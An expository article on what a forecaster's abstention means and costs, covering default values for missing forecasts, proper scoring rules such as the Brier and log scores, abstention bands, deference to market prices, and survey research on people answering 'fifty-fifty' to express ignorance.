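# What a system should report when it declines to give its own probability

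## What happens when a system gives no probability

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 100 percent that states how likely an event is, such as rain tomorrow or a party's victory in the next election. Weather services and prediction market users have long made such forecasts, and language models now make them too. Sometimes a forecaster is asked a question and declines to give a number, which is called abstention. The number or score that somebody then uses in place of the forecaster's own is called the default.

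When a system gives no probability, someone nearly always fills in a default, because people who use forecasts cannot do much with a blank. Leaderboard organisers, for example, need a score for every entrant. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a benchmark that gives language models 1,000 questions about future events at a time. The organisers require every model to answer every question so that they can compare scores on the same questions. They count a missing forecast as the model's error and fill in a naive forecast. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a later set of test environments for forecasting agents, similarly replaces unusable answers with equal probabilities for all the listed outcomes. Under such rules, a garbled answer and a deliberate refusal can receive the same number.

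Averages raise the same difficulty. In *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, Neyman (2024) imagines a meteorologist who must give the governor of Florida a single probability that a hurricane will hit Miami, and who has three weather models that put it at 10, 25 and 70 percent. Their simple average is 35 percent. Suppose the third model returns nothing. Averaging the other two gives 17.5 percent, so leaving the third model out has the same effect as filling in 17.5 percent for it and averaging all three. Filling in 50 percent instead would give an average of about 28 percent.

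The governor then has to decide what to do. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, consider a precaution that costs one tenth of the loss it would prevent. It is worth taking whenever the probability of the event exceeds one tenth. If a 100,000-dollar loss has a 25 percent probability, for example, spending 10,000 dollars prevents an expected loss of 25,000. Someone without a forecast still has to take the precaution or not, and doing nothing makes sense only if the probability is below one tenth. So even a person who refuses to give a probability acts as if it were above or below one tenth.

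### An event at 10, 22 or 25 percent

Suppose that events of a certain kind have happened in 10 percent of past cases. That is the base rate. On a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay one dollar if the event happens, the contract costs 22 cents, and traders commonly read such a price as a probability of 22 percent. (The reading is approximate. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of when language models forecast better or worse than markets, cautions that prices only partially identify what traders on average believe.)

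Two systems receive the question. The informed system's own probability is 25 percent, based on all its information, including the price. The uninformed system has only the base rate, so its own probability is 10 percent.

The informed system's 25 percent already takes the market's 22 percent into account, so the three-point difference is what the system can add to the market. A system that had reached 25 percent without seeing the price might well move towards 22 after seeing it.

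### Beliefs and how to score them

A probability in this sense is a forecaster's degree of belief, given the information they have. Two forecasters can hold different probabilities for the same event without either having made a mistake. Neyman illustrates how evidence changes a belief with a disease that 0.1 percent of people have. Someone who knows nothing else about their own case starts with that figure as their prior. They then test positive on a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for people with the disease as for people without it. Their odds of having the disease rise from 1:999 to 10:999, or a probability of about 1 percent. By the same arithmetic, a move from 10 to 25 percent takes the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, so the informed system's evidence, taken together, must be three times as likely if the event is going to happen as if it is not.

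No single outcome can show that 25 percent was the right belief, but a long series of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) defines a forecaster as well calibrated if the events they give a probability close to some value happen about that often. Of 40 events given 25 percent, about 10 should happen. A forecaster can meet this standard while knowing very little. The uninformed system could say 10 percent for every event of this kind and be perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts wouldn't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. The paper notes that on questions about rare events, repeating the base rate can even produce better calibration than trying to work out each case.

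Scores compare each forecast with what happened, and some reward forecasters for reporting probabilities they don't believe. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting site Metaculus shows this with the question of whether a fair die will show a six. Suppose the score is the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who says 17 percent, which is about right, gets 0.83 when the die doesn't show a six and 0.17 when it does, for an average of 0.72. A forecaster who says 5 percent averages 0.80. A scoring rule is proper if its expected value is best when the forecaster reports the probability they believe.

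The Brier loss is such a rule. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. The informed system, which states 25 percent, has a loss of 0.75², or 0.5625, if the event happens and 0.25², or 0.0625, if it does not. Because the system believes the event has a 25 percent chance of happening, its expected loss is 0.1875. If it said 20 or 30 percent while still believing 25, its expected loss would rise to 0.19.

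Figures from different sources may not be directly comparable, because some authors, including Neyman, add up the squared errors over all the outcomes, which doubles the result on a yes/no question. *Forecast-Dojo* does the same, so its penalty of 0.5 for an unusable answer to a two-outcome question is equivalent to a loss of 0.25 on the scale that Karger and colleagues use.

The other common proper rule, the log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, and higher is better. The informed system's 25 percent scores ln 0.25, about −1.39, if the event happens and ln 0.75, about −0.29, if it does not. Of the two rules, the log score penalizes misplaced certainty much more heavily. Metaculus calculates that going from 99 to 99.9 percent gains a forecaster 0.009 when they are right and loses them 2.3 when they are wrong. A forecast of zero for something that then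 happens scores minus infinity, so a scorer who treats a blank as a zero could ruin a forecaster's entire record over one unanswered question. This is a practical reason to choose the default for blanks carefully.

### Four kinds of default

| Default | What it is | In the example | Who usually chooses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance value | The same probability for every possible outcome | 50 percent | The scorer |
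| Base rate | How often such events have happened before | 10 percent | The system or the scorer |
| Outside estimate | A probability from a market, crowd or expert | 22 percent | The scorer, the aggregator, or a system that defers |
| Prior | What somebody believed before the evidence in question | 10 percent for a person who knows only the history, 22 for one who trusts the market | The reader or the aggregator |

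An ignorance value is attractive because a scorer can apply it without knowing anything about the subject. Karger and colleagues enter 50 percent for missing forecasts on the questions they generate from datasets, such as whether protests in a country will increase. A forecast of 50 percent has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens.

A base rate requires somebody to decide which past cases count as similar, and sometimes the system has to do this itself. In one of their prompts, Karger and colleagues tell the model to return a number under all circumstances and to "pick the base rate" if it cannot answer. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025), an analysis of luck and skill in prediction tournaments, similarly advises human forecasters to use the historical frequency if their adjustments to it tend to go in the wrong direction.

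Professional forecasters give base rates openly. The US Climate Prediction Center divides the temperatures of past seasons into three equally large classes (below, near and above normal) and publishes the probability of each class for the coming season. Where it favours none of them, it marks the map "EC", for equal chances. With three equal classes, the base rate and the ignorance value are both one third, so a reader cannot tell from the number which one the forecaster meant. Huug van den Dool (2012), in *Notes About CPC Seasonal Prediction*, recalls that the same situation has been called "indeterminate", "climatological probabilities" and "equal chances" at various times. A National Weather Service description from 2004 reserves EC for areas where forecasters cannot determine a favoured class, which sounds like abstention. In the Climate Prediction Center's *Prognostic Discussion for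 Long-Lead Seasonal Outlooks* (2026), EC covers areas where the forecast probabilities are similar to the historical ones, which sounds like a forecast. But the same document attributes EC over the Southwest to wide disagreement among the forecasting tools. A reader who sees only the map cannot tell which of these meanings applies.

An outside estimate brings in information that the abstaining system may not have. When a forecast was missing on a question taken from a prediction market or forecasting site, Karger and colleagues originally entered the crowd's forecast on the due date. They conceded that some might find this overly generous, but they did not want to give an advantage to entrants who simply collected the same numbers from the websites. A system can also submit a borrowed estimate as its own. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and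 Karger reported in autumn 2025 that several models copied the market forecasts in their prompts. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact market value on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's. Such a model appears to have answered every question, but it has often, in effect, abstained and chosen its own default.

Unlike the other three, the prior belongs to a particular person. It may equal the base rate, as it does for Neyman's patient before the test, or it may already reflect a market price and much other information. A reader who receives no forecast, and learns nothing from its absence, keeps their prior.

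Scorers can also assign a score directly, without a probability. Metaculus gives 0 for any tournament question that a user did not forecast. The meaning of that 0 depends on the scale. On the site's Baseline score, a forecast of 50 percent on a yes/no question gets 0. On its Peer score, which it uses for tournament rankings, 0 means doing as well as the other forecasters did on average, which is often much harder.

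### Reasons for abstaining

A system that abstains because it has nothing to add to the default is abstaining honestly. Whether it has anything to add depends on the default as well as on the system. If the default is the base rate, the uninformed system has nothing to add. The same is presumably true if the default is the market price, since traders can look up the base rate too. But if the default is 50 percent, even the uninformed system's 10 percent is useful information, and abstaining withholds it.

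Forecasting systems often have nothing to add. Neyman mentions that weather forecasts from physical simulations, run on some of the world's fastest computers, do worse than historical averages beyond ten days. In *The Copier Line*, an outside analysis of the benchmark that Karger and colleagues set up, Dominus (2026) tested 527 entries against the market price on the day the forecasts were due. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus had allowed for the number of tests. Most entrants would have scored better by giving no forecast if the scorer had used that price instead.

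A system may also decline to give its own probability to save on searches. *TimeSeek* describes a system's options as forecasting directly, searching for information and then forecasting, or deferring to the market price, possibly with a limited budget for searches. A system that defers to stay within that budget might have improved on the price by searching further. Such a deferral falls outside honest abstention as defined here, because the system had, or could have had, something to add, but it is not deceitful.

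Finally, a system or its operator may deliberately withhold a probability. If the operator of the informed system plans to buy contracts at 22 cents, announcing a belief of 25 percent could drive up the price before the purchase. Seeing no probability, a reader might wrongly conclude that the system had no relevant information and fall back on 10 percent. An empty field looks the same in all of these cases unless the system also states its reason.

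### Declining a probability and answering "I don't know"

Tests of language models also contain factual questions, such as who won a certain match in 1987, and a model can answer these with "I don't know". This resembles declining to give a probability, but the test's designers score the non-answer itself rather than substituting a default answer. They may score it the same as an error or give it an abstention credit, a fixed score that does not depend on the true answer. A default probability, by contrast, usually makes the abstaining system's score depend on the outcome. With a default of 10 percent, the Brier loss is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it does not. The loss is the same either way only when the default is 50 percent.

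"I don't know" also conveys less when the question is about the future. Someone who says it about the match in 1987 admits to lacking a fact that others have. Both systems could truthfully say that they do not know whether the event in the running example will happen, and that answer would hide the difference between 10 and 25 percent.

Some tests ask about future events but give a fixed score for abstaining, as a factual test with abstention credit does. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past events to agents as if they had not yet happened. It asks open questions, such as which team will win the 2026 Super Bowl, and the agent names teams and gives each a probability. An agent that abstains scores 0. An agent that gave 55 percent to the Chiefs and only 15 percent to the Seahawks, who won, would score below zero even though it listed the right team.

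## How the default changes the choice between answering and abstaining

Suppose a scorer announces in advance that any blank will count as 22 percent. Leaving the field blank then has the same effect as typing 22, so abstaining gives the system no new option. Under a proper scoring rule, where honest reporting is best, the system therefore cannot expect to gain by abstaining, and its expected loss is easy to calculate.

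### The cost of abstaining

Let p be the system's belief after it has taken the default into account, and let r be the number that enters the Brier loss. The loss is (1 − r)² if the event happens, which the system thinks has probability p, and r² if it does not. The expected loss is therefore

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this identity to prove that the Brier loss is proper. The term p(1 − p) reflects how uncertain the event is, peaks at 0.25 when p = 50 percent, and can't be reduced by any choice of r. A system that answers honestly sets r = p, so its expected loss is p(1 − p). If the system abstains, the scorer sets r to the default d, which adds (p − d)² to the expected loss.

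Abstaining raises the informed system's expected loss from 0.1875 to 0.25 if the default is 50 percent, to 0.21 if it is the base rate, and to 0.1884 if it is the market price.

Under the log score, the cost of abstaining is

p ln(p/d) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − d)).

Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each outcome, it takes the logarithm of the system's probability divided by the default's, then averages these logarithms, weighting each by the system's probability for that outcome.

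| System | Default | Cost of abstaining, Brier loss | Cost of abstaining, log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (25 percent) | 50 percent | 0.0625 | 0.131 |
| Informed (25 percent) | Base rate, 10 percent | 0.0225 | 0.092 |
| Informed (25 percent) | Market price, 22 percent | 0.0009 | 0.0025 |
| Uninformed (10 percent) | 50 percent | 0.16 | 0.368 |
| Uninformed (10 percent) | Base rate, 10 percent | 0 | 0 |

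The table has no row for the uninformed system with the market price as the default. The formula applies only when the system has access to the default's value, and the uninformed system does not have access to the price.

The expected loss from abstaining can depend on whether the Brier score or the log score is used. Under the Brier score, a system that believes 52 percent and faces a default of 48 percent has an expected loss of 0.0016, and so does a system that believes 5 percent and faces a default of 1 percent. Under the log score, the second system's expected loss is about thirteen times the first's (0.041 against 0.003), because the default is only a fifth of the probability the second system believes.

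The result holds for every strictly proper score, which is what Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score under which no other report does as well as the true belief. Abstaining with a known default is never better than answering, and it is equally good only when p = d. Neyman explains this with a graph that plots the score an honest forecaster expects against the forecaster's belief. The curve bends upwards. Someone who believes p but reports d expects a score equal to the height, at p, of the tangent to the curve at d. The curve lies above that tangent everywhere except at d, so abstaining lowers the expected score by the gap between them at p.

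Neyman points out that the same gap measures the value of information that moves a forecaster from d to p. When the default is the base rate, the informed system's gap of 0.0225 is therefore the value, in Brier score, of everything it has learned beyond the base rate.

Small changes to a score can break the rule. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, considers a log score that avoids infinite penalties by treating any probability below 0.1 percent for the actual outcome as 0.1 percent. This score is no longer proper. A system that believes an event has a 0.05 percent chance gets the same penalty for reporting 0.05 percent or zero if the event happens, but scores slightly better with zero if it doesn't. If the default were zero, that system would do better to abstain than to answer honestly.

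### Beliefs that are wrong

The formula calculates the system's expected loss from its own belief, so if that belief is wrong, abstaining may turn out to be better. Suppose events that the informed system gives a 25 percent chance happen 20 percent of the time. Answering then adds 0.0025 to the average loss because the forecast is five points off, while the market's 22 percent adds only 0.0004. A system that knew about this error would have lowered its forecast to 20 percent.

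In *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval*, Wang (2026) tested models on questions of this kind. In some of the tests, a model sees a chart of past prices, and its forecast is scored twice, once as if the price then rose and once as if it fell. The right probability is therefore 50 percent by construction, and a model that abstains with a default of 50 gets the best possible average score. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave probabilities that were on average 22 points away from 50, which alone raised its average Brier loss by about 0.05. It would have scored better by abstaining every time, even though its stated probabilities implied that each answer was worth giving.

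### Markets as a running example of the rule

In some prediction markets, traders who abstain give up expected profit whenever their belief differs from the current price. In a market that uses the logarithmic market scoring rule, a computer program quotes the price and trades with everyone. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) explains that a trader who moves the price earns the log score of the new price minus the log score of the old one. A trader who does nothing earns zero, as if they had submitted the current price as their forecast. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* (2014) notes that the expected profit from trading is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the trader's belief and that price. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) describes such a market in which AI traders can buy, sell or hold. An AI trader that cares only about its expected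 profit in the current round should hold only if the price already equals its belief, and otherwise trade until it does.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov apply the same idea to the Brier loss. Their benchmark uses questions from the prediction market Polymarket and gives each AI agent an "Alpha Score", which is the loss of the market price minus the loss of the agent's forecast. An agent that repeats the price scores zero. Subtracting the price's loss preserves the incentive to be honest, because the agent cannot influence that loss. Dividing by a reference score is riskier. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores, which express a forecaster's improvement over a reference as a fraction of the possible improvement, are generally improper.

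The informed system's expected Alpha Score in the running example is 0.0009. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an average advantage of 0.02 takes about 350 resolved questions. Under the standard formula, detecting an advantage of 0.0009 takes about 6,500 independent questions like the one in the example (for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level with 80 percent power). The system is right to answer, but the benefit may not be detectable in its record for years.

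### A bonus for abstaining

Now suppose the scorer subtracts a bonus b from the loss of any system that abstains. Abstaining has an expected loss of p(1 − p) + (p − d)² − b, so the system does at least as well by abstaining whenever

(p − d)² ≤ b.

This condition holds when p is within √b of the default, d. The abstention band is the range from d − √b to d + √b, cut off at 0 and 100 percent. A penalty of b for every stated probability, for example to reflect the cost of having a person check it, produces the same band.

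With a bonus of 0.01, √b is 0.1, so a system would abstain when its probability is within ten percentage points of the default. This band runs from 40 to 60 percent if the default is 50 percent, from 12 to 32 percent if it is the market price, and from 0 to 20 percent if it is the base rate. The informed system, at 25 percent, would abstain if the default were the market price and answer if it were the base rate or 50 percent.

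A system abstains when its probability falls within a band centred on the default, so an abstention does not always mean that the system is uncertain. When the default is 10 percent, a system that gives the event a 1 percent chance abstains, although it is nearly sure that the event will not happen. With the same default, a system at 50 percent answers, despite being about as uncertain as it can be. A reader who knows the default and the bonus can infer from an abstention only that the system's belief is near the default. This amounts to uncertainty only when the default is 50 percent.

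Under the log score, the band is narrower when the default is close to 0 or 100 percent. With a bonus of 0.01, the band runs from about 43 to 57 percent for a default of 50 percent, and from about 6 to 14.5 percent for a default of 10 percent.

Trading fees create similar bands in real markets. *Bounded-Loss Private Prediction Markets* (2017) proves that in its market a trader can expect a profit after the fee if their belief differs from the price by at least twice the fee. In *A General Theory of Liquidity Provisioning for Prediction Markets* (2023), one type of fee deters a trader only if their belief is within a set distance of the price. A trader who stays out of such a market may be well informed and believe the price is roughly right.

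Engineers face the same choice when they design sensors that incur a penalty for each transmission. *Fundamental limits of remote estimation of autoregressive Markov processes under communication constraints* (Chakravorty and Mahajan, 2015) studies how to trade that penalty against the receiver's errors, using threshold strategies. If the receiver has the threshold, the lack of a transmission also gives it information about the value. In *Optimal Communication Scheduling and Remote Estimation over an Additive Noise Channel* (2016), the best policy sometimes keeps the sensor silent even when transmissions are unlimited. This is because the channel is noisy, and an interval that contains the value can be more useful to the receiver than a garbled reading of it.

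The incentive is different when a scorer fills in nothing for skipped questions and averages the loss over only the questions that a forecaster answered. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that a forecaster with an average loss of 0.16, which equals 0.2 × 0.8, should skip every question with a probability between 20 and 80 percent, even if they know the probability exactly. The informed system would skip the running example, however far its probability was from the market price, because its expected loss of 0.1875 would worsen such an average. Under this rule, abstaining does suggest uncertainty about the outcome.

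### A default that the system cannot see

The scorer may also fill in a number the system does not know when it decides whether to abstain, such as the market price on a later date. The system could not have reported this number itself, so the argument against abstaining no longer applies.

Call the unseen default D. Suppose that it comes from a calibrated source that knows everything the system knows and more. If the system saw D, it would adopt D as its own belief. The average of the values that it thinks D might take must therefore be p. Once D is in place as the forecast, the expected loss is D(1 − D). Averaging over the possible values of D, with E standing for the average, gives

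E[D(1 − D)] = p − E[D²] = p(1 − p) − Var(D).

Var(D) is the variance of D, its average squared distance from p. Abstaining lowers the expected loss by exactly this amount.

In the running example, suppose the uninformed system thinks the market price has a 0.6 chance of being 2 percent and a 0.4 chance of being 22 percent. The average is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 22 = 10 percent, which matches the system's own probability. The variance is 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096. If the system answers 10 percent, its expected loss is 0.09. If it abstains and the scorer uses the price, its expected loss falls by the variance, to 0.09 − 0.0096 = 0.0804.

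Variance in the price lowers the expected loss from abstaining only if it comes from information about the event. Satopää, Jensen and colleagues (2015), in *Partial Information Framework*, show that the variance of a calibrated forecast increases with the information behind it, up to the variance of the outcome itself. A source that always repeated the base rate would have no variance and would not reduce the uninformed system's expected loss, while one that always knew the outcome would report 0 or 100 percent and eliminate the entire loss of 0.09. But if the price moved between 2 and 22 percent independently of the event, the same variance would raise the expected loss from abstaining to 0.0996. The system therefore needs a reason to think that the price moves because traders know something.

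Holzmann and Eulert (2014) prove the general result behind this in *The role of the information set for forecasting*. When two forecasters both use their information correctly and one knows everything the other knows and more, the better-informed one has the better expected score under any strictly proper rule, unless the extra information never changes the forecast. Under the log score, the uninformed system improves its expected score from −0.325 to −0.270 by leaving the question to the market.

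### When the system knows something that the source does not

A language model might have read a local news report that no trader has seen. It then has to weigh what it would gain from the traders' information against what the score would lose by ignoring its own. Let X be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Under the Brier loss, abstaining is better when

2 Cov(D, X) > E[(D − p)²].

The covariance, Cov(D, X), measures how strongly the default tends to be higher when the event is going to happen. The right-hand side is the average squared distance between the default and the system's belief, and it grows as private evidence moves the belief away from the likely price.

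Suppose the uninformed system receives one piece of private evidence that is independent of the traders' evidence given the outcome. The table shows its expected Brier loss if it answers without seeing the price, if it abstains, and if it looks up the price and combines it with its own evidence before answering.

| Private evidence | Belief before seeing the price | Answer alone | Abstain | Look up the price, then answer |
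|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 percent | 0.0900 | 0.0804 | 0.0804 |
| Three times as likely if the event is going to happen | 25 percent | 0.1875 | 0.1754 | 0.1474 |
| Nine times as likely if the event is going to happen | 50 percent | 0.2500 | 0.3338 | 0.1750 |

With the weaker evidence, abstaining is still better than answering alone, because the traders' information is worth more than the system's, even though the system expects their price to be too low. With the stronger evidence, abstaining would be a serious mistake. In both cases the best option is to look up the price and then give a probability, which uses all the information. A rule that allows a system only to answer alone or to defer leaves some of that information unused.

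Philosophers have studied when a person should defer to an expert whose opinion they have not yet heard. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) argue that deferring to someone means preferring to make any decision with their probabilities instead of your own. They prove that this is equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as you are on every reasonable measure of accuracy. An expert can fail this standard even if their average forecast matches your own belief. In one of their examples, a person gives two possibilities 50 percent each, and a supposed expert always gives 80 percent to the false one. The expert's forecast for either possibility averages 50 percent, the same as the person's, but the expert's Brier loss is 0.64 and the person's is 0.25.

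The expert does not have to be perfectly calibrated, either. The blog post *local trust* describes a hypothetical forecaster, Alice, who is slightly overconfident. When she gives rain a 75 percent chance, the listener thinks 70 percent is about right. The listener's own probability before hearing from her is 40 percent. The listener would still rather let Alice decide whether to take any bet on rain than decide using 40 percent, and would do even better by hearing her forecast and correcting it to 70 percent.

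### Paying for an estimate before knowing it

The abstention band applies to a system that already has a belief and only has to decide whether to state it. A system that must search before forming a belief cannot tell in advance whether that belief will fall inside the band, because it does not know what the search will find. It has to decide whether to search by comparing the resources a search would use with the average gain from searching.

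If the uninformed system faces a default of 10 percent, looking up the market price is worth 0.0096 to it on average, the variance calculated above. It should search only if the resources the search uses are worth less than that. If the scorer will fill in the market price instead, the search is worth nothing, since the system gets the benefit of the price by abstaining.

Proper scores can differ greatly in how much research they encourage. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020) describes a forecaster who can flip a biased coin any number of times before predicting it. Someone who never flips it and reports 50 percent is just as honest as someone who flips it a thousand times, but much less precise. Every proper score rewards both for reporting what they believe, but the number of flips worth making depends on the score. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring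 Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, look for the rule that makes a forecaster willing to pay the most for information when payments have fixed limits. For a yes/no question, they find a best rule that pays the same for every report above the prior, and the same for every report below it. Such a rule strongly encourages the forecaster to find out which side of the prior the truth is on but gives no extra reward for the exact number, so a scorer who wants both research and precise probabilities has to compromise.

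### What the results assume

These results all assume that the system's only goal is a good expected score on the question. An operator who plans to trade on the informed system's belief, for example, may accept a Brier penalty of 0.0009 to keep that belief private. Experts may also have a stake in the decision that their forecast will influence. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, addresses this problem with scores for experts who recommend an action as well as predict its result.

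The formulas also require a single value for p. If a system can only narrow the probability to between 15 and 35 percent, its loss from abstaining with a default of 22 percent could be anywhere from 0 to 0.0169. A bonus of 0.01 falls within that range, so the band rule does not determine whether the system should answer.

Finally, the system must be risk-neutral, meaning that it maximizes its average score regardless of how much the score varies. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who believes a project has a 75 percent chance of success and receives a payment of 100 × (1 − Brier loss). An honest report pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, or 81.25 on average. A report of 50 percent pays 75 either way. A sufficiently cautious analyst will take the certain 75, either by reporting 50 percent or, if the default is 50 percent, by abstaining.

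Caution does not always favour abstaining. If the informed system answers 25 percent, its two possible Brier losses are 0.50 apart. If it abstains, they are 0.56 apart with the market price as the default and 0.80 apart with the base rate. Abstaining is then both worse on average and riskier, so a cautious system has even more reason to answer. Abstaining is less risky than answering when the default is closer to 50 percent than the system's own belief.

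## Fifty percent and other values meant to express ignorance

Fifty percent is the easiest number for a scorer to defend entering for a blank. It requires no data, favours neither side of a yes/no question, and stays the same when the question is reversed. The US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of older Americans, randomly assigns homeowners to be asked how likely their home is to be worth more in a year or how likely it is to be worth less (HRS, 2020). A default of 10 percent would record blanks as pessimistic answers in the first group and optimistic answers in the second, while 50 percent would treat both groups alike.

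Caution is another reason to report 50 percent. Any other number can turn out to have a higher Brier loss, so someone who wants to minimize the largest possible loss has to choose 50. However, a system with better information could expect a lower loss by using it.

The older justification is the principle of indifference: if the evidence gives no more reason to expect one possibility than another, each should get the same probability. Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on the idea two centuries ago, and John Maynard Keynes gave it this name in 1921. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes put forward a more general rule, maximum entropy. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

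−(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ),

which is the log score an honest forecaster expects, with the sign reversed. It is 0 for a certain outcome, 0.325 for a 10 percent event and 0.693, its highest value on a yes/no question, at 50 percent. Jaynes's rule is to choose the probabilities with the highest entropy among those that fit what one knows. With no information, that gives every outcome an equal share. If one knows that a die averages 4.5 over many rolls instead of the usual 3.5, the shares rise from about 5 percent for a one to about 35 percent for a six.

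The rule therefore supports 50 percent only when the scorer has no other information. In the running example, a scorer who accepts the base rate as a constraint must enter 10 percent.

### Two outcomes or three

Suppose two unknown football teams are about to play. If the question is whether the home team will win, there are two possibilities, and the principle of indifference gives a home win a probability of 1/2. If the question is whether the match will end in a home win, a draw or an away win, there are three, and the probability of a home win drops to 1/3, even though we have learned nothing about the teams. Maximum entropy has the same problem, because someone has to list the outcomes before calculating it.

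Entering 50 percent for a declined forecast causes problems when a benchmark splits one event into several yes/no questions. If it asks separately about a home win, a draw and an away win, the probabilities add up to 150 percent and the three Brier losses total 0.75. Entering 1/3 for each would give a better total of 0.67 whichever result occurred. For an election with ten candidates, the totals are 2.5 with 50 percent for each and 0.9 with 10 percent for each.

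*Forecast-Dojo* avoids this mistake by giving each listed outcome an equal share of the probability, but the default then depends on which outcomes someone chose to list. For example, adding a candidate with no chance of winning lowers the favourite's share.

The philosopher Roger White defended the principle in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) by blaming the judgements people feed into it. If the evidence supported a home win exactly as well as "no home win", and a draw exactly as well as a home win, it would also have to support a draw exactly as well as "a draw or an away win". That is absurd, and the absurdity arises before any probabilities are assigned, so at least one of the claims of equal support must be false. This rescues the principle, but a scorer still needs knowledge of football to find out which claim is false.

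### What people mean by 50 percent

A 50 percent meant to express ignorance does more harm because readers often cannot tell it from a forecast. When the base rate is 10 percent, a forecaster needs strong evidence to reach 50 percent. A reader who mistakes an expression of ignorance for such a forecast may raise their own probability from 10 to 50 percent for no reason.

Surveys show that people use 50 percent both to state a probability and to express ignorance. *Fifty-fifty=50%?* (Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin, 1999) examined why suspiciously many people had answered 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying of breast cancer. In two studies, this spike appeared when people had to come up with a number themselves and vanished when they could choose from a scale with the options written out. Apparently some people who had no idea thought "fifty-fifty" and turned the phrase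 into a number.

When someone under 65 puts their chance of living to 75 at exactly 50 percent, the Health and Retirement Study asks whether they think the two outcomes are about equally likely or are "just unsure about the chances." The 2020 questionnaire has the same follow-up for older people's chances of reaching a later age and for the chance of working full-time after 62. Hudomiet and Willis (2012) report in *Estimating Second Order Probability Beliefs from Subjective Survival Data* that about two-thirds of people asked the follow-up say they are just unsure.

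These people could have answered "don't know", which interviewers can record, but few respondents seem to want that option. In the 1998 survey, only 5 percent refused the probability questions, while 15 percent of the answers were 50. If two-thirds of those also meant "unsure", about one answer in ten was an abstention recorded as a forecast.

In Hudomiet and Willis's model, a person considers a spread of values for their chance of survival, reports the most plausible one, and says 50 percent if none stands out. This explains the spikes in the data at 0, 50 and 100 percent well, while a model in which people report the average of their spread does not. It also means that someone who knows very little can give an extreme answer. For example, if a person at first finds every probability equally plausible and then learns that two similar relatives both lived past 80, the most plausible value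 becomes 100 percent, although the average of the spread is only 75 percent.

People seem to know when their probability estimates are poor. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether each number was a good estimate or they did not know the chances. Respondents chose "don't know" more often for 50 percent than for other numbers. The numbers they marked "don't know" also correlated less strongly with age, diseases and visits to specialists.

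A researcher who looks only at answers of 50 percent will miss some of the answers that carry no information. Gouret (2015), in *What can we learn from the fifties?*, used a survey from 1999 to 2001. The survey first asked people for the lowest and highest value a 1,000-dollar investment might have after a year, and then for the chance that it would exceed various amounts. Someone who says that the lowest possible value is 600 dollars should be nearly certain that the investment will be worth more than 500. If they answer 50 percent, the answer probably doesn't reflect a clear belief. By this kind of check, at least 65 percent of the 50s carried no information. But the 50s made up at most 70 percent of the answers that failed the check, and most of the rest were other round numbers.

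How much this distorts the results depends on how they are used. Among people over 84, who have low chances of reaching the ages the survey asks about, 16 percent of answers were 50. If the other answers averaged 10 percent, the 50s would raise the overall average to above 16 percent. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, propose redistributing the excess 50s over other values. But *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions* fits a model to six of the Health and Retirement Study's questions and finds that allowing for rounding, 50s that express ignorance, and missing answers has no large effect on the estimated distribution of beliefs. This finding is less reassuring for a reader who needs to know what a single forecast means than for someone who studies thousands of answers.

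In *Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (2018), Bruine de Bruin and Carman randomly assigned a representative Dutch sample to give probabilities by typing a number or clicking on a visual scale. The scale reduced answers of 0, 50 and 100 percent, especially among people who were less comfortable with numbers, and its answers predicted health outcomes at least as well as the typed ones. Readers can also be the source of the confusion. Mandel and Irwin's *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (2021) reports an experiment with 1,202 people in which presenting probabilities in words produced more of the "fifty-fifty" effect than presenting them in numbers.

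All these respondents were people, and the proportions may be quite different for language models. But asking a model a follow-up question is as easy as asking a person.

### Whether ignorance should have a number

Some people who answer 50 might prefer to give a range. Hudomiet and Willis describe a survey by the economists Manski and Molinari that offered this choice. About half the respondents said their number was exact, and the rest gave ranges that averaged 18 percentage points wide. Surprisingly, people who had answered 50 did not give much wider ranges than the others.

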